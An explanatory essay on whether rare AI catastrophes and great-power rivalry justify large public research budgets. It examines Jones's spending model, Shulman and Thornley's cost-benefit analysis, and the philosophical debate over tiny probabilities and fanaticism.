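# Justifying large public research spending by rare catastrophes and great-power rivalry

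## The two arguments and the calculation behind them

Governments often defend large research budgets by pointing to an unlikely disaster that would do enormous damage, or to a rival state that might get ahead. Both arguments have long been used in defence, public health and space research, and both are now part of the debate over how much public money should go to artificial intelligence (AI) research.

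The arguments from rare catastrophes and great-power rivalry lead to very different budgets. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) calculated that spending at least 1% of GDP every year to make an AI catastrophe less likely could be worthwhile. For the United States, that is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress on the security implications of trade with China. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a program like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at every cognitive task.

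Jones's money would fund safety research, which aims to make a catastrophe less likely or less severe. The commission's money would mostly fund capability research, which aims to make the technology more powerful. Either counts as public research spending if the government pays, whether the work is done in state laboratories, universities or companies.

### The catastrophe argument

1. Advanced AI has some chance of causing a catastrophe: an event that kills a large share of all people, or does comparable damage.
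2. The loss would be so great that even a small fall in that chance is worth a large sum.
3. Research can bring about such a fall for less than that sum.
4. Companies and private donors will not pay for enough of this research.
5. So the government should pay for it.

China is not on this list, and the argument would work just as well in a world with only one country. It also does not require a high chance of catastrophe. Jones told Gilson that a 1% probability would be enough to make economically large measures worthwhile.

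In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley rest their argument on the danger to people alive today. Many writers on existential risk (the chance of human extinction or an equally permanent loss) have put the welfare of people not yet born first. Shulman and Thornley think that case goes too far, since it would have governments impose extreme sacrifices on the living for minuscule reductions in risk. The AI research they want governments to fund includes work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), on understanding how these systems work internally, and on the rules and institutions that should govern them.

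The claim that research can lower the risk at an acceptable price is easy to overlook. If AI were very dangerous but no known research would reduce the danger, the danger might be a reason to stop building AI, but it would not be a reason to fund more research.

### The rivalry argument

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject the case for racing, but they set out four assumptions behind it. An argument for a research budget needs a fifth, about what the money would achieve:

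1. It is technically feasible to build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while its competitors do not will have a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate everyone else.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage.
4. A rival is racing to AGI, or is likely to.
5. Public money would improve the country's chance of getting there first.
6. So the government should fund the race.

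In the rivalry argument, the danger comes from the rival, and the technology itself could be perfectly safe, so the argument mostly supports capability research. It also gives some support to safety research, because an army has little use for a system it cannot control, but only as far as safety helps to win.

Two of the assumptions are in serious dispute. The first is that AI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that this would happen only if military capability leapt ahead very suddenly and the new system could undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent. If the gains came gradually, other states could keep up. The second is that China is racing. Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission, said flatly that it was in Martina and Tong's (2024) Reuters report on the proposal, *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan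 Project-Style AI Initiative*. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see no clear sign of this in China's public statements and actions, though they warn that American talk of a race could push China into one.

### The combined argument

Some people fear both the technology and the rival, and conclude that a country has to lead in order to be safe. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, made this case in an essay of June 2024. Rendall and colleagues quote his central claim, that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver": the leading country can give up part of its lead to spend more time on alignment. Set out in steps:

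1. Someone will build AGI soon, whatever this country does.
2. A country that is well ahead can afford to slow down for safety, and a country in a close race cannot.
3. This country would slow down if it were well ahead.
4. So it should fund capability research for the sake of safety.

The conclusion does not follow yet. It needs the further premise that leading lowers the total risk, including whatever extra risk the effort to lead creates. A small formula makes this clearer. Let q be the probability that the country gets to AGI first, a the probability of catastrophe if it does, and b the probability of catastrophe if the rival does. Then

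total risk = q × a + (1 − q) × b

In an example with invented figures, the country has a 50% chance of coming first, and the risk is 4% if it wins and 8% if the rival wins, so the total risk is 6%. A crash programme raises the chance of coming first to 70%, which lowers the total to 5.2%. But if the programme also makes both sides hurry, and this adds one percentage point to the risk whoever wins, the total is 6.2%. That is slightly higher than without the programme, even though the country is more likely to win.

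Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to expect such an increase. A race would leave less time to work on alignment, divert money from safety research, encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate. They also doubt that the United States would slow down once ahead, since the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern for alignment. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI able to overpower a superpower's armed forces would also be a mortal threat to the state that built it, if that state lost control of it.

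Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, setting out the other side's case, give a decent reply to some of this. They note that progress in alignment may depend on progress in capability, because findings about weak systems may not carry over to strong ones, and strong systems could do some of the alignment research themselves. On that view, slowing capability research would slow safety research too. This seems a good reason to let safety researchers work with the most capable systems available. It is a weaker reason for haste, because researchers also need time with each system before the next one arrives.

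Even people who want the United States to stay ahead of authoritarian states can accept part of the criticism. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) advises leaders of a state project to keep open the option of abandoning speed if compelling evidence shows that they cannot build AGI both quickly and safely. Without that option, the lead could never provide the extra safety that Aschenbrenner had in mind.

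### When a dollar of research is worth spending

All these arguments end in a claim about money, and the same basic test applies to each. A government should keep spending on research while

(fall in probability per extra dollar) × (loss) > $1

The left side is an expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For instance, a 1% chance of losing $1,000 has an expected cost of $10. The test concerns the *extra* dollar because the first millions usually go to the most promising projects and later millions achieve less. At some point the next dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety, and spending should stop there.

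Suppose there is a 1% risk of a $10 trillion loss, and a $1 billion research programme would cut that risk by one hundredth, from 1% to 0.99%. Lowering the probability by 0.0001 saves $1 billion in expectation, so the programme as a whole just breaks even. If the risk were only 0.1%, the same programme, still removing one hundredth of it, would save $100 million in expectation and lose 90 cents of every dollar spent. To break even, it would have to remove a tenth of the risk, or the loss at stake would have to be $100 trillion.

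The example uses three of the five inputs that matter in practice: the probability of the catastrophe, the size of the loss, and the effectiveness of spending, which is how much a given amount of research lowers that probability.

One is the rival's response. If a rival matches every dollar of capability research, the country's chance of coming first may not change at all, and both sides have paid for a faster race. Safety research works differently. A rival that copies it makes its own systems less dangerous, and the original money does more good than its sponsor planned. (Safety research can also have a bad spillover, if its results help someone to build more powerful systems.)

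The other is the benefit the money would produce if spent elsewhere. A government that could get $3 of benefit per dollar from road safety or vaccines should want more than $3 from AI research, so the $1 in the test is a minimum.

### Putting figures on the inputs

Officials use the value of a statistical life to compare deaths with dollars. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay at most $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying. That amount is called their willingness to pay. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies use. Economists estimate willingness to pay by asking people or by observing their choices, such as how much extra pay they demand for dangerous work.

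On this scale, the $10 trillion loss in the example equals a million deaths, somewhat fewer than the 1.3 million that Jones gives for Covid-19 in the United States. In an extinction, the loss of 330 million American lives would come to $3,300 trillion. A $1 billion programme that removed one hundredth of a 1% risk of extinction would therefore save $330 billion in expectation. If the probability were ten times lower, the programme would still save $33 for every dollar spent. But both results assume that $1 billion can remove a hundredth of the risk.

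Shulman and Thornley consider a more realistic case, a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that is projected to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that it would lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade, which would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. They use a low value of $7 million per life and discount the result by 7% a year, because cost-benefit analysis gives less weight to later benefits. The package is still worth at least $646 billion to the United States.

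Probabilities are harder to estimate than values. Where possible, analysts start from a base rate, which is how often that kind of event has happened. Shulman and Thornley count about one pandemic as bad as Covid-19 per century, which suggests a risk of 1% a year. No event has ever killed 5 billion people, so they estimate that risk from near misses, statistical models and trends in technology.

For AI, the result is close to deep uncertainty, where nobody can defend any single probability. Jones starts from 1%, while the AI researchers in a survey he cites gave a median answer of 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Going by the example above, that difference alone would make a programme five or ten times as valuable.

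### Why a state would pay

Safety research is largely a public good, because people benefit from it whether or not they have paid, and one person's benefit does not reduce anyone else's. A company that makes extinction slightly less likely cannot charge everyone who benefits. It also has too little to lose, since its owners, as investors, can lose at most the value of the company, while the damage could be thousands of times larger.

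Competition makes this worse. Jones told Gilson that the AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Each company reasons that the others will continue regardless, and that it might at least be more careful than they are. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a similar problem in safety testing. When one company cuts back, the others feel pressure to follow, and they all end up with less safety than they would prefer and about the same relative positions. As one possible remedy, Jones suggests taxing GPUs, the chips that run AI systems, to pay for safety research.

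The same problem arises between countries. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their conservative figures, it would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

Capability research needs less public money, because companies can sell the results. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a 2025 New York Times column, contrasts the trillions of dollars going into faster AI development with an estimate that the world had spent little more than $100 million in the previous year on reducing AI's existential risk. The estimate comes from grant databases, so it probably misses much of the safety work inside companies. National security is also a public good, as supporters of a state race can point out, but they would still have to show that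 public money adds to what companies already spend rather than replacing it.

### The fragility objection

The most obvious objection to all these calculations is that their results are proportional to inputs nobody has measured. If the probability, the loss or the effectiveness is ten times too high, so is the estimated benefit, and the recommended budget can change even more sharply. In Jones's model the best amount to spend falls to zero if the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, and it is zero in about a third of his 10 million simulations. Effectiveness may be the weakest input. Jones initially assumes that spending a full year of US GDP would remove about a quarter of the risk from AI. Shulman and Thornley's preferred estimate is that $400 billion, little more than 1% of that sum, would remove over a quarter of a wider set of risks (a cut of 0.5 percentage points from about 1.85%).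 Even the cautious minimum of 0.1 points that they use in their calculation implies that each dollar is more than ten times as effective as Jones assumes. All of these figures are judgements. The true values could just as well be higher than the guesses, so the objection does not show that governments should spend nothing, but a precise-looking budget is only as reliable as its least certain input. The rivalry argument has a similar weakness. The commission's recommendation contains no estimate of how far a given sum would improve America's chance of reaching AGI first, and Martina and Tong noted that it came without any specific investment strategies.

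## Economic models of how much to spend

Jones reduces the problem to a single choice. For one period, which he takes to be about ten years, people divide their income y between consumption c and mitigation x, meaning any spending that makes an AI catastrophe less likely. At the end of the period there is some chance that everyone dies. If that does not happen, people live out the rest of their lives in safety. The model assumes that AI will be developed in any case, so people decide only how much to spend on making it safer. They choose x to maximise

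u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is utility, the satisfaction people get from consuming c. δ(x) is the probability of extinction after spending x, V is the utility of the remaining years of life, and β discounts that utility because those years lie in the future.

People should keep spending until the last dollar costs them as much enjoyment today as it gains them in expected future life:

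u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

This is the test from the previous section, with utility in place of money. Jones then rewrites it in terms of s, the share of income that goes to mitigation:

s / (1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of life

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is what a person's remaining years are worth, as a multiple of annual consumption. If a life is valued at $10 million and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year, the multiple is roughly 180. Jones takes 0.01 as a low figure for the elasticity and 1% for the risk, which means people should spend about 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP.

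Nobody has measured the elasticity. Jones calls a value of 0.01 plausible, at which 1% more spending would lower a risk of 1% to 0.9999%. In a January 2025 draft, he described spending at least 1.8% of GDP as "likely optimal", but by March he had softened this to "could be optimal".

### The risk function

The elasticity changes as spending grows, so a full solution needs a formula for how spending affects the risk. Jones uses

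δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0 × exp(−αNx)

The first term is the part of the risk that spending cannot remove. The second is the removable part, which shrinks towards zero as spending rises, with each extra dollar achieving a little less than the one before. N is the number of people who each spend x, and α measures how effective their spending is. Since α is hard to estimate intuitively, Jones derives it from an easier quantity, ξ, the share of the removable risk that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate. The conversion is αN = −T × ln(1 − ξ), where T is the length of the period in years.

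| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ0 | Risk of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| φ | Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| ξ | Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates | 50% | 0–99% |
| T | Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |
| V/u′ | Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90–270 |

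The model also assumes that future utility loses 1% of its weight per year and that θ, which governs how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer, equals 2. Jones scales down the value of life because people will be ten years older when the danger arrives. A 40-year-old with 40 years to live will then have 30 left, worth $7.5 million instead of $10 million, or about 135 years of consumption.

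### What the model recommends

Under Jones's baseline assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
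| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| Modest weight on future people | 29.5 | 0.56% |

Only the last case gives any weight to people not yet born. Jones assumes as many future people as there are people today and values each of their lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, which triples the value at stake. This weight is still tiny compared with that given by writers who count trillions of future people.

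To account for uncertainty about all the inputs at once, Jones ran 10 million simulations that drew each input at random from the ranges in the first table. The best spending level averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs where it was zero fell to 12.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones picked, so 65.1% is not the probability that spending at least 1% of GDP would be right.

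The abstract of the published chapter, Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), keeps the conclusion about 1% of GDP from the working paper's abstract. The main change is in the period of danger, from "the next decade" to "the next decade or two".

### Where spending falls to zero

The two shares from the simulations, 65.1% and 33.1%, cover more than 98% of runs, so the best spending was almost always either zero or a huge programme of at least 1% of GDP.

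Spending is worthwhile only if the first dollar is. In the model this requires

αN × φ × δ0 × β × V/u′ > 1

With the baseline values, the left side is 6.93 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.904 × 135, or about 4.2. The initial risk δ0 is the factor of 0.01, so the product drops below 1 when δ0 is less than 1% divided by 4.2, which is 0.24%. Jones's shortcut, which rounds some of the factors, gives 3 and a cut-off of 0.33%.

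He stresses that halving the risk to 0.5% still leaves spending at 8.3% of GDP. But halving it again, to 0.25%, lowers spending to about 0.6% of GDP, and at slightly lower risks spending falls to zero. A risk of 0.26% would justify spending about 1% of GDP, over $300 billion a year in the United States, while a risk of 0.23% would justify spending nothing, and nobody can estimate the risk finely enough to tell the two apart.

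The cut-off comes from the shape of the risk function. On an exponential curve, the first dollar has a limited effect and later dollars have less, so if the first dollar's effect is worth less than a dollar, the best amount is zero. Other curves fit equally well with Jones's assumption that spending a year's GDP eliminates half of the removable risk. If the share eliminated grows with the square root of spending, for example, the first hundredth of that sum eliminates 5%, compared with 0.7% on the exponential curve. The first dollars are so productive on the square-root curve that the best amount is never zero. At a risk of 0.1%, it would be about 0.2% of GDP a year, whereas on Jones's curve it is zero.

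It is reasonable to use a curve that starts steep if a few cheap and promising projects are unfunded, or one that starts flat if research achieves little until a field has enough trained people and equipment. The choice of curve therefore matters most for small and medium budgets, which are the ones governments are likely to consider.

### Ten years of benefits, one year of costs

A more serious problem with the numbers is that they imply the spending would lose about 70 cents of every dollar. In slides from August 2025, Jones repeated his assumption that spending a year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million per life, that cut of 0.25 percentage points is worth $25,000 to each person, while a year's GDP is about $85,000 per person.

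The recommended programme also costs more than it is worth. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs around $134,000 per person and lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000.

The March 2025 working paper seems to reach its result by mixing two units. It measures the value of life in years of consumption, but mitigation as a share of income over the whole ten-year period. Spending 10% of income therefore amounts to one full year's GDP, and the risk function counts it that way. But when the model weighs lost consumption against the value of life, it treats the same 10% as a tenth of a single year's income. The model thus counts ten years of spending towards reducing the risk but only one year of that spending as lost consumption.

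Charging for all ten years makes mitigation ten times as expensive relative to its benefits. Each of Jones's baseline answers then belongs to a risk ten times as high:

- The best spending is 15.8% of GDP if the risk is 10%, and 8.3% if the risk is 5%.
- The cut-off below which spending is zero rises from 0.24% to about 2.4%.
- At a risk of 1%, the best spending is zero.

By a rough calculation, about four-fifths of the simulated runs would also come out at zero, instead of a third. The back-of-the-envelope figure falls too, from 1.8% to about 0.18% of GDP a year over a decade.

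After the correction, a 1% risk and Jones's baseline assumption about effectiveness are no longer enough to justify spending several per cent of GDP, but other assumptions can still justify large budgets. The surveyed AI researchers' median answers of 5% and 10% for the risk would still support very large ones. If the risk is 1%, research would have to be more effective than Jones assumes, or the curve steeper. The first dollar pays for itself if spending a year's GDP would eliminate at least 80% of the removable risk, whereas Jones assumes half. With the square-root curve, a 1% risk justifies spending about 0.2% of GDP a year, or some $70 billion. That is fairly close to the sum at the end of Jones's slides, a third of 1% of GDP or $100 billion, which he calls "straightforward to justify".

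### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones introduces his argument with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a death rate of around 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as high, so he suggests a similar sacrifice might make sense.

The comparison shows that a rich society will give up a lot of income when many lives are at stake, but it is much less useful for setting a budget. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. The 0.3% is also the death toll that remained after people had changed their behaviour, so judging what the 4% achieved would require knowing how many more would have died otherwise. People who stayed at home in 2020 immediately lowered their own risk, whereas taxpayers who fund AI research get an uncertain benefit that is shared with everyone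 else.

Even taken at face value, the pandemic comparison supports a smaller programme than Jones's baseline. If a 0.3% risk justified losing 4% of one year's GDP, a 1% risk would justify losing about 13%, or 1.3% a year over a decade.

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raised several of these issues in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, his conference comments on the paper. He admired the attempt and agreed that a lack of data is no reason to abandon an important problem. But he pointed out that Covid-19 caused identifiable deaths and had well-defined response costs, while the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what the money would buy. He suggested climate change as another comparison, because its trends are more predictable and its disasters more concrete. He puts current American spending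 on climate change at 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP. Under Jones's baseline, the country would spend more than ten times as much on AI risk, which is far less well understood.

Lashkari also questioned the elasticity. If it is 0.01, a 1% risk justifies spending about $1,000 per person. Jones's baseline justifies nearly $14,000, largely because the elasticity in that solution is 0.275.

His other comments concern what the model leaves out, including the link between safety and development. Jones treats mitigation as a separate item in the budget, but most proposals for making AI safer would also affect how fast companies develop it. Any delay to useful products is part of the cost of a safety measure, though some safety research may pay for itself by making AI more useful.

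A second omission is ambiguity aversion, a dislike of risks whose probabilities are unknown. One way to model it is to plan for the worst probability that seems credible. In Jones's original accounts, someone who thinks the risk lies between 0% and 2% would plan for 2% and spend 23.2% of GDP. But ambiguity aversion alone doesn't determine the budget, because the effectiveness of spending is just as uncertain. In the worst case research achieves nothing, so the same cautious person would spend nothing.

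Third, people in Jones's model choose one level of spending and keep to it until the danger has passed. A real government would learn along the way and could change course, so early research on the size of the risk and on which safety methods work is more valuable than the model implies. Being able to change course also weakens the case for committing at the outset to ten years of very high spending.

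### How much risk to accept

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, drop the assumption that AI will be developed in any case and let a benevolent planner refuse to build transformative AI, meaning AI that performs every economically valuable task better than people. Consumption grows by 1.75% a year without transformative AI. Growth could rise to 30% a year if it is built, but everyone might die as soon as AI takes over the important decisions.

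In the paper's central case, the planner would build the technology only if the risk of immediate extinction were below 0.28%. (One passage says 0.0028%, but the table behind it gives a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.) If extinction were certain eventually, the planner would build the technology only if extinction were at least 196 years away.

These answers depend enormously on θ, the same parameter that Jones sets at 2. With everything else in the central case unchanged, the highest acceptable risk is:

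- about 45% if θ is 1,
- 0.28% if θ is 1.5,
- about 0.001% if θ is 2.

When θ is 1, utility rises without limit as people get richer, so a chance of great wealth can be worth a large risk. When θ is above 1, utility approaches a ceiling, and people who are already near it would gain little from more wealth but still lose a great deal by dying. Jones found the same pattern in a 2024 study, summarised in his slides. In exchange for 10% growth, people would accept a 33% risk of extinction if θ were 1, but 2% or less if it were 2 or 3. If AI also halved death rates from disease, they would accept about 25% even with θ at 3, because they would be trading one risk of death for another.

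The 0.28% figure also depends on how Growiec and Prettner measure consumption, which their formula expresses as a multiple of the minimum people need to survive. The results in their tables fit the formula only if people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which implies that a person could survive on roughly a dollar a year. This puts people within half a per cent of the maximum possible utility before AI has made anyone richer. It also makes one year of life worth more than 400 years of consumption, compared with about six in Lashkari's slides. Raising the minimum enough to match Lashkari's figure increases the acceptable risk in the central case from 0.28% to about 16%. So 0.28% is a poor guide to how safe AI should be before anyone builds it.

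Their estimates of willingness to pay are more robust. They assume that nobody can stop AI, and they set θ at 1, which keeps the estimates low. To avoid a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction 50 years later, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year forever. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the figure is about 25%. For the immediate 1% risk alone, their formula gives 19%, which falls only to 15% if a year of life is worth six years of consumption.

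The 19% willingness to pay is for a guarantee that the risk will disappear, which no one can offer, so it should not be read as a budget. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, and they may well be right. But their model has no equivalent of Jones's ξ, so its result is the same whether research would remove most of the danger or none of it.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

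Shulman and Thornley do not use this kind of model. Their package of measures, described in the previous section, would cost less than $400 billion and be worth at least $646 billion to the United States.

The estimate of the danger uses the philosopher Toby Ord's figures for the next hundred years: a 10% risk of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% risk of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% risk of a full-scale nuclear war. Together, these risks come to about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

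About 80% of the years of life saved would belong to Americans already alive, whose share of the benefit is $517 billion. The package therefore passes a cost-benefit test even excluding benefits to people not yet born. The $646 billion estimate also uses deliberately low inputs. With Shulman and Thornley's preferred reduction in risk (0.5 percentage points instead of 0.1), the Department of Transportation's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

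The case for the package is weaker if it is valued by the years of healthy life it adds, which is how health economists often value treatments. At $100,000 per year of life, the package is worth about $412 billion, barely more than it costs. At $50,000, a threshold American analysts often cite, it would be worth about half that and would not justify its cost, although Shulman and Thornley believe that many of the individual measures still would. They consider $50,000 too low because it dates from the 1990s and ignores inflation and income growth since then.

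Most of the money in the package would go to vaccines, protective equipment and detecting new diseases. Shulman and Thornley's itemised costs total about $320 billion, of which up to $10 billion, or 3%, would go to AI safety and governance. Much of the pandemic spending can be justified without forecasting an unprecedented disaster. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year.

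The AI research has to be assessed separately, because the benefits of a good vaccine programme could otherwise hide a useless AI programme. On the same conservative values, $10 billion of AI research breaks even if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. That seems a small reduction to expect from a decade of work on a risk that many researchers put at several per cent. This estimate would support a budget of billions, and perhaps tens of billions, but not hundreds of billions a year unless later dollars reduce the risk nearly as much as the first.

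### The weight of future generations

Longtermists hold that the fate of future generations should be a major concern today, and many think it would be an overwhelming loss if those generations never existed. That premise leads to extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, which Shulman and Thornley object to. A government that acted on it might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents would be cut off from the world and trained to restart civilisation. It would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for this, and voters would soon vote it out. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much, and that voters could accept it. They leave a small role for projects that mainly benefit the distant future, such as refuges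 to help civilisation recover, if people today are willing to pay for them.

The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised the longtermist calculation of what reducing extinction risk is worth. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in this and every future century, people who survive this one can expect about five more (1 divided by 0.2). Removing all of this century's risk therefore gains 20% of five centuries, which is one century. If the risk were 50% per century, survivors could expect two more centuries, and removing this century's risk would gain 50% of two, which is again one. However high the risk, the gain is never more than one century of life, so the long future is less valuable to protect if the world stays dangerous.

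Longtermists can answer that the danger is temporary. If humanity gets through a few dangerous centuries and the risk then becomes extremely low, the future could last millions of years, and surviving the present would matter a great deal. But this answer requires a reason to expect the risk to fall that far and stay there, which a high estimate of today's danger from AI does not provide.

Thorstad's objection does not affect the argument from present lives, and it only slightly weakens Jones's modest case for future people, which counts only as many of them as are alive now. A government can therefore support a substantial research budget without taking a position on the value of the distant future. It would need to take a position before spending far more than present people would want for their own protection.

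### Several catastrophes at once

The same money could also be spent on preventing catastrophes unrelated to AI. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that a government would get the wrong total if it asked what people would pay to prevent each possible catastrophe and added up the answers.

In the model, catastrophes strike at random and destroy part of what people consume. People would permanently give up a share w of their consumption to prevent one kind of catastrophe. The share they would give up to prevent two kinds is not the sum of the separate shares, w1 and w2, but when θ is 2, the values of w / (1 − w) do add up.

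Suppose people would give up 50% of their consumption to prevent either of two catastrophes alone. If w is the share they would give up, w / (1 − w) is 1 for each catastrophe and 2 for both together, so they would give up 67% to prevent both, rather than 100%. Each further cut hurts more because they have less consumption left.

This can change which projects a government should choose. Suppose preventing each of these catastrophes costs 45% of consumption. Each project passes a cost-benefit test by itself, since people would pay 50% to prevent either catastrophe. But doing both would take 45% of consumption and then 45% of what remains, or about 70% in total, which is more than the 67% people would pay to prevent both. The government should therefore prevent only one.

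The effect almost disappears for small sums. If preventing each of two catastrophes is worth 1% of consumption, preventing both is worth 1.98%, so a government can assess a $10 billion research programme in isolation with little error. The error becomes serious at the scale of Growiec and Prettner's figures. If people would pay 25% of consumption to remove each of four dangers, addition gives a total of 100%, while Martin and Pindyck's formula gives 57%.

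A further complication is that a person saved from one catastrophe may die in another. Jones notes that his model could allow for this by giving less weight to the future, and he expects it to make little difference as long as the other risks are small. Ord estimates that the risks from nuclear war and pandemics are smaller than the risk from AI but of a similar order, which is a good reason to budget for all three together.

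## Can expected value be trusted when probabilities are tiny or unknown?

Tiny probabilities and unknown probabilities call for different remedies, but people who distrust expected value often conflate them. An asteroid more than 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth about once every 150 million years, so the chance of such an impact in the next century is roughly 1 in 1.5 million, a figure scientists know fairly well. The probability of an AI catastrophe may be several per cent, but nobody knows it well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists unbounded value and imprecise probabilities as separate challenges to expected utility theory, the version of expected value that measures outcomes by their utility.

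### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagined an unarmed mugger who claims magical powers and asks Pascal for his wallet. The wallet holds 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep an extravagant promise at one in 10 quadrillion, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The expected gain is 100 days, against the loss of one, and Pascal hands over the wallet. If Pascal had thought the chance was smaller, the mugger could have promised more days.

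In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that a large enough stake can outweigh any probability, however small. A fanatical funding agency would always give its money to the applicant with the largest claim. If 10 billion people live in each century for the next billion years, 10¹⁷ people are still to come, and a project with a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction would save 100,000 lives in expectation. The agency would choose that project over a vaccine programme certain to save 50,000 lives, but it would reject it for any similar project whose sponsor described a future with more people. This problem can arise even when applicants are honest. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the magic in the original Pascal's mugger story with plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic beliefs about how everyday actions might affect it.

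One reply is that bigger promises are less believable. Bostrom's Pascal makes this point when he gives a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting 100 livres back but a much lower chance of getting 20,000. Large claims would have no advantage if the probability always fell faster than the promised amount grew, but nothing guarantees that it will.

Refusing to be fanatical has drawbacks too. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. Each later swap again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, so each looks worthwhile. After 50,000 swaps, the person dies that night, holding a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that had less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working.

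Anyone who thinks about this case has to accept one of three awkward positions. They can be reckless and take the whole series of deals. They can be timid and refuse at least one swap that offers vastly more for almost the same chance. Or they can deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, chooses the reckless option, and his main example concerns research funding. A donor can spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or on speculative physics that has a minute chance of letting blissful lives continue forever. Wilkinson thinks the physics is better, however small the chance. He doesn't rest this on expected value theory. One of his arguments uses a series of trades, each accepting a slightly lower chance of a much larger benefit. Another is that if there is a ceiling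 on how much good outcomes can count for, the value of a new benefit depends on how close the world already is to that ceiling, and so on things nobody can now influence, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt. Beckstead and Thomas similarly argue that it would be odd if rescuing hundreds of millions of people from poverty hardly mattered because things had gone well in a remote galaxy long ago.

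The main problem for Wilkinson's view comes from the St Petersburg game. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, which saves two lives if it happens on the first toss, four on the second, eight on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds one life to the expected total (½ × 2, then ¼ × 4, and so on), so the expected total is infinite. But every actual prize is finite, so a fanatic would always prefer to give up whatever they had won and play again. Beckstead and Thomas show that recklessness leads to similar conflicts with very plausible principles of choice, and that a reckless person would prefer any chance of an infinite gain to any finite gain, even a certain one. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, adds that fanatics also face the more general difficulties they raise for moderates.

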